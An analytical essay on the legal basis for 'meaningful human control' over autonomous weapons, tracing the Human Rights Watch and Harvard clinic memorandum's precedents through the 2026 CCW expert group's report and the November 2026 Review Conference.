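Command responsibility supports the organisations' argument better than state responsibility, which they discuss alongside it. A court must find that the accused was the superior of those who committed the crime, knew or had reason to know of it, and failed to prevent or punish it. In *Kayishema* (1999), the international tribunal for Rwanda called the "material ability to control the actions of subordinates" the touchstone. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the International Criminal Court's treaty, requires "effective command and control" over the forces concerned. The organisations compare this control with meaningful human control because both involve the power to prevent harm.

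Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic present control in the rules on responsibility as a threshold for liability. Article 28 of the Rome Statute goes a little further. It makes commanders criminally responsible for crimes their troops committed as a result of a "failure to exercise control properly", so a commander who has control must use it. Among the rules on responsibility, this comes closest to the duty the organisations wanted.

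Each element changes if a machine takes the subordinate's place. A machine can be under an officer's authority only in the sense that a vehicle is. The commander's knowledge would come from test results and sensor data instead of reports from junior officers, and a commander without technical training might not recognise a warning. The commander could not punish the machine, as the organisations accepted in their passage on accountability, and could not refer the case to prosecutors unless another person was at fault. The only remaining duty is prevention, which for a fast weapon may mean little more than deciding not to launch it.

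Even if the standard of "effective control" from command responsibility carried over perfectly to machines, it would require less than Human Rights Watch and IHRC ask for. A colonel has effective control of a battalion without approving each shot, and the soldiers choose many of their own targets. The law accepts this because the soldiers are themselves responsible people who can refuse an unlawful order. Applied literally to machines, the same standard would let a weapon select and engage targets as long as a commander could stop it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC therefore need a further premise, that a machine may not have the discretion that a private has. They argue for it on moral grounds earlier in the memorandum, but the cases on command responsibility do not establish it.

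### Pollution and hazardous waste

The organisations found control as a positive obligation in environmental law. The 1982 Convention on the Law of the Sea requires states to "prevent, reduce and control pollution of the marine environment". Three later treaties on hazardous waste that crosses borders have "control" in their titles: a global convention of 1989 and regional ones for Africa (1991) and the South Pacific (1995). The organisations call this body of law a promising model because controlling pollution and controlling weapons both protect unintended victims.

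"Control" means something different in these treaties. States control pollution by passing laws, monitoring discharges, enforcing the rules and making polluters liable, and no official has to decide on each barrel of waste. A defence ministry that tested its weapons, trained its operators and licensed its exports could claim to control autonomous weapons in this sense while letting them select their own targets. The precedent is still useful because it shows that states will accept a duty to regulate dangerous things, including the monitoring and enforcement that a requirement of human control would also need.

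### Does existing law already require control?

These precedents do not add up to a general duty of human control, and many lawyers would not look for one there. *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* describes two views, and neither supports finding such a duty in the precedents. The first is that human control adds no new requirement, because the existing rules do not distinguish between a person who attacks directly and a machine that selects the target. The second is that human control would be a new principle alongside distinction, proportionality and military necessity.

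The article takes the former view. It argues that a commander who obeys existing law will use human judgement anyway, by considering the likely presence of civilians, the expected military advantage and the weapon's limits before using it. Precautions at the planning stage are enough if the planning assumptions stay valid for as long as the weapon is deployed. That condition is hard to meet, as the example of the nine-hour radar hunter suggests, and the article does not explain how a commander would know when the assumptions had failed.

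A better starting point for the strong conclusion would be the duties that Article 57 of Additional Protocol I places on those who plan attacks. The organisation Article 36 started from these duties that same month, but the memorandum does not cite them. One can think that existing law suffices and still accept the modest conclusion. The Australian article, for example, argues that national policy should mention meaningful human control and that a treaty would have some value because it would hold other armies to the same standard.

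### How the organisations developed the method

Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic returned to legal precedent in October 2020 with *New Weapons, Proven Precedent*. Docherty was again the lead writer, and four of the clinic's students contributed. In 2016 the organisations had searched international law for references to control, but this time they looked for a precedent for each of the treaty elements that the campaign had published in 2019.

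Human Rights Watch cited Article 48 of Additional Protocol I as a precedent for a general duty to maintain meaningful human control. Article 48 broadly requires parties to distinguish civilians from combatants, and later articles apply that duty by forbidding certain attacks and requiring precautions. One model for the positive obligations was the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires a state to assess the risks of an arms export and refuse it if the risk of serious abuse is overriding. The organisations used the Chemical Weapons Convention to answer the worry that a ban would hold back civilian robotics, because it restricts toxic chemicals as weapons and protects peaceful trade in them. They again cited the 1995 laser protocol as a precedent for an early ban, but soldiers would have aimed those lasers themselves, so that example has no bearing on human control.

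Comparisons like these require less of the old treaties, because a drafter can borrow the layout of Protocol I without showing that its drafters worried about machines. The organisations also became more careful about wording, and admitted that the landmine, biological and chemical weapons treaties "do not employ the word 'control'". They dropped the 1907 convention without comment, but kept the Canadian explanation of command-detonated mines, the 1969 texts, command responsibility and pollution.

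Alongside "effective control", the memorandum cites the "overall control" test from *Tadić*, a case before the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, as further evidence that the law requires substantial control. This weakens the parallel with control over individual attacks, because overall control is the looser standard. It can cover a state that helps to organise and plan an armed group's activities without directing each operation. The International Court of Justice declined to use it for state responsibility in the same 2007 judgment that the memorandum quotes.

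The other new material came from non-legal sources. Researchers at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center had compared 36 sets of principles for artificial intelligence from governments, companies and civil society, and found human control of technology in 64 percent of them. The organisations used these documents to support the components of control in the 2019 treaty paper. The principles are not binding, and some are permissive. The organisations quote one from a 2017 list drawn up at Asilomar in California, that humans "should choose how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". They read it as support for limits on where and when a weapon may operate, but it would also allow a general to let a weapon pick its own targets.

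## How did the phrase spread, and what did states do with it?

According to the count in the memorandum, at least nine states spoke about human control over weapons at the CCW's 2014 expert meeting, and at least 27 did so in 2015. At least a dozen considered such control necessary, and at least 18 asked for further discussion of it. By November 2015, nine states had called for a ban.

The number of states mentioning human control probably did increase, but the count does not measure support for a legal requirement. The organisations counted only statements posted on the UN's website, and they included any mention of human control, whether a government called it meaningful, appropriate or effective. Israel is among the 27 states counted for 2015, although it had argued the year before that a requirement of meaningful human control was unnecessary. The Czech Republic wanted decisions to kill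 to stay under meaningful human control, but said the challenge was to establish what that would entail.

Human Rights Watch and IHRC also wrote that calling for a ban amounts to requiring meaningful human control. The governments concerned may not have agreed, since in 2015 the two demands came mostly from different governments. Of the nine that wanted a ban, only Ecuador and the Holy See appear in the organisations' lists of states that had mentioned human control. The other seven included Cuba, Egypt and Pakistan. Denmark, Germany and Japan had mentioned human control without asking for a ban.

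### "Appropriate human judgment"

The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment", which comes from a 2012 US Department of Defense directive. Under the directive, the design of an autonomous weapon must leave commanders and operators able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department kept this requirement when it updated the directive in January 2023.

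Human Rights Watch and IHRC thought the American phrase seemed to express the same idea as their own. In 2019, the ICRC also treated the two as equivalent, describing the standard for autonomous weapons as meaningful human control or, "put another way", appropriate levels of human judgement.

But an officer can exercise judgement without having much control. The officer in the radar-hunting example may plan carefully and still be unable to intervene after launch. Israel said in 2014 that people already exercise judgement when they design, test and deploy a weapon. On that view, they can finish exercising it before launch. Delegates were still arguing about this in 2026.

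### The African Commission, the Council of Europe and the ICRC

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights said in its 2015 comment on the right to life that machine autonomy in war should be under meaningful human control. It set a stricter standard for policing, which good design alone could not satisfy: officers using advanced technology "must remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". In 2016, two UN special rapporteurs, independent experts on unlawful killings and on freedom of assembly, echoed the commission on policing and recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control.

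The memorandum cites both texts, so it cannot have inspired either of them. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a body of national legislators, called for human control over autonomous weapons in 2023. Diplomats and campaigners had been using such language for a decade by then, so the Assembly's call is not evidence that the legislators took it from the memorandum.

The ICRC has changed its wording several times. In 2015, it reported broad agreement among states on keeping human control over the critical functions of weapons, and urged them to work out what makes control "meaningful or adequate". In September 2026, its delegate told the GGE that the law of armed conflict does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. The delegate said the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, according to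 the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate. This wording is close to Article 36's "individual attacks", but it would allow a machine to select the target as long as its user had limited what it could hit.

In the title of *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement of 18 November, the ICRC warns states to "preserve meaningful human control over the use of force". Six days later, the title of ICRC president Spoljaric's speech to the UN Security Council, *ICRC president* (2026), referred only to "human control", so the president evidently did not consider the word "meaningful" essential.

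### Drafting without the word "meaningful"

The GGE's task from 2024 to 2026 was to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, collected proposals in a "rolling text" that delegates revised over two and a half years.

The 18 December version of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human operator" in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set its target parameters in advance. Like the campaign's 2019 treaty paper, this description avoids the circularity in the memorandum's definition. In comments on a later draft, the ICRC (2026) called the description workable and said states must not weaken it.

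In den Bosch explained the final version to delegates on the last day of the talks. According to a United Nations transcript, he said the description depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. It covers a weapon if people choose a class of targets and the machine selects which objects in that class to attack, but not if the people planning the attack have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. The radar hunter would be covered because the officer chose only a class of target, enemy radars, and left the munition to select which radar to attack.

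The December text proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint, an Indian news site. "Context appropriate" had replaced "meaningful". In March 2026, the United States suggested referring instead to good-faith human judgement and care, which would have removed "control" as well. The drafters kept "control" in the text. UNODA's programme for the GGE's final session in September lists a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

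### The argument over word order

The July 2026 draft used the phrase "human judgment and control". At the September session, In den Bosch suggested replacing this with "control and human judgment". Docherty, the memorandum's lead author, addressed the meeting on 1 September. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), she recommended putting "human" before both nouns.

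Israel supported the new order because it thought the old one encouraged people to read the text as requiring ongoing human control while a weapon operates. Britain and Japan also supported the change. Britain regarded human mechanisms as only one part of a broader set of controls, and thought the essential thing was for human judgement to apply the law.

Norway was very sceptical and called even "human judgment and control" a major concession. Pakistan worried that "control" without "human" could suggest that "a machine could control itself". Its delegate argued that control is as human as judgement because people set a weapon's area, duration and targets. That is true of Pakistan's examples, but a program that stops an attack when it detects a civilian vehicle is also a kind of control, and the British wording seems to leave room for it.

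The more important dispute was about when people have to exercise judgement. The chair's suggested text allowed people to exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" from the expected effects that the use would comply with the law. Norway objected that this seemed to treat a decision before activation as sufficient in every case, although the duty of constant care in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I may require a new assessment when circumstances change. Israel had the opposite concern. It feared that the clause would require a human determination for each use, which it did not think was legally required.

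Ireland proposed that people should also retain the capacity to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore answered that this seemed to require constant control, which would be impossible for an air defence system with only seconds to respond. Norway replied that people need the capacity only when the law requires them to make a judgement. This seems a good answer to Singapore, because an air defence crew can make its judgements before switching the system on. During a nine-hour search, however, the facts can change.

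Pakistan saw a related danger in making care the standard, because a commander might satisfy a duty of care even if nobody could limit what the weapon did.

### The report of September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. In den Bosch proposed that the delegates "stop the clock" that evening, and the meeting ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch.

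The report appears to have kept the new word order. A few hours before adoption, Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment" throughout the text, and In den Bosch used the same words when he presented the report a week later. Human Rights Watch's summary has "human control and judgment", but that may be a paraphrase.

The text lost other provisions in the last days. In den Bosch deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. A United Nations transcript of 3 September records that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while In den Bosch feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Human Rights Watch reports that the final text also lost its references to design and development, ethical considerations, and predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for insisting on changes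 to provisions that had wide support.

These losses affect much of what the memorandum asked for. Human Rights Watch and the clinic wanted to prohibit the development and production of fully autonomous weapons as well as their use, and they put the moral argument first. The adopted text bases control on compliance with the law. Human Rights Watch adds that the text refers only to international humanitarian law, which would exclude the memorandum's argument from human rights. In den Bosch described the scope as international law "applicable in armed conflict", and Norway had understood similar American wording to include human rights law where it applies in war.

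### How the measures compare with the 2016 demand

Docherty's statement lists the July draft's measures to support control. A responsible chain of command would allow a human to assess whether an attack was lawful and ethical. Users would limit the scale of an operation, the types of target, the time and area, and the number of engagements. Only a human could change the targets or the mission, and people could deactivate or neutralise the weapon.

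The limits on time, area and targets correspond fairly well to the memorandum's "when, where and how" and "what or whom". The ability to deactivate a weapon goes further than the memorandum's definition, which did not include a power to intervene. The draft required less human control over target selection, because a person could choose the type of target and let the machine choose the object, whereas the organisations had wanted human control over selection in each attack.

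A limit on the number of engagements would have come closest to control over individual attacks. Norway explained that a weapon could be made to stop after a set number of engagements until somebody reauthorised it. In den Bosch dropped this limit in his suggestions. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered it, but joined Nigeria, the ICRC and others in asking him to restore it because it gave concrete guidance.

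Governments also disagreed about whether the measures were compulsory. Egypt and the ICRC considered all of them necessary, although the ICRC pointed out that the text set no maximum area or duration. Israel called them practical tools that a state might use in some circumstances, and Canada did not regard them as cumulative obligations. Norway praised the chair's introductory wording because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. If the ability to deactivate a weapon is compulsory, nobody may launch the radar hunter with no radio link, but if it is one example among several, a careful choice of area and time might be enough.

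The paragraph numbers changed between drafts. The July draft put the requirement and the measures together in paragraph 36. The chair's suggestions moved the measures to paragraph 38, and the draft of 3 September had them in paragraph 37. On the last day, Türkiye referred to "36D", on mission parameters, which suggests that the measures ended up in paragraph 36 again.

Türkiye said that it could join the consensus only on the understanding that references to control and human judgement "do not establish new legal standards" or require constant direct control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. It reminded the meeting that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I and said that it did not want the group's work to become a step towards a binding treaty.

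A week later, Russia went further at a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate called human control important for complying with the law but wanted to leave its "specific forms and methods" to states. If each government decides what control means, it can approve any weapon it likes, and an agreement that control is necessary has little practical effect.

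Little connects the report specifically to the memorandum. Docherty is the clearest link, but she was asking delegates to keep an existing draft, and the group apparently did not follow her advice on the word "human". The limits on time and area also resemble Article 36's paper of April 2016, the campaign's treaty components of 2019 and the ICRC's proposals. Britain and Norway argued from Article 57, which the memorandum does not cite. Panama described human control as the product of more than ten years of discussion and mentioned the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president. None of the three states mentioned the memorandum.

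### The Review Conference of November 2026

The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide on the group's future work. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations by then. Seventy of them were among the 128 parties to the CCW, but under the consensus rule a majority cannot start negotiations.

Austria wanted the conference to authorise negotiations on a protocol. It argued that countries would otherwise develop their own interpretations of the law, and that another round of discussion would not resolve the questions the group had left open. Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama put forward a proposal for negotiations before the conference. Other supporters of new rules pointed to gaps in accountability, since existing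 law places duties on states and people, not on machines.

Russia, the United States and Israel held that existing law is sufficient. Russia also told the preparatory meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that it saw no convincing case for more restrictions. China asked for a mandate acceptable to everyone and did not commit to a treaty at that meeting.

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. At its midpoint, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* listed the supporters of a binding agreement. There were far more of them than the nine states that wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2015, but the two figures measure support for different things. The text under discussion in 2026 combined prohibitions on some systems with regulation of others, so a government could support such an agreement and keep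 many weapons that select their own targets.

The talks ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026), a Reuters report in a Pakistani newspaper, says that some formal meetings had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Negotiators spent much of the last night on a few words. They agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 and left open whether it would be legally binding.

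The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the agreement a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". Stop Killer Robots criticized the "watered-down mandate", and Frederico Meyer, the Brazilian ambassador, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The agreement is better for the campaigners than a simple extension of the talks, because the parties now have a text and a date. But Russia, the United States and Israel gave up very little, since any one of them can still block a treaty in 2028.

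Some observers and former military officials therefore want states to consider negotiating outside the current UN framework, as Canada did with landmines and Norway with cluster munitions. Supporters could then agree on a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined.
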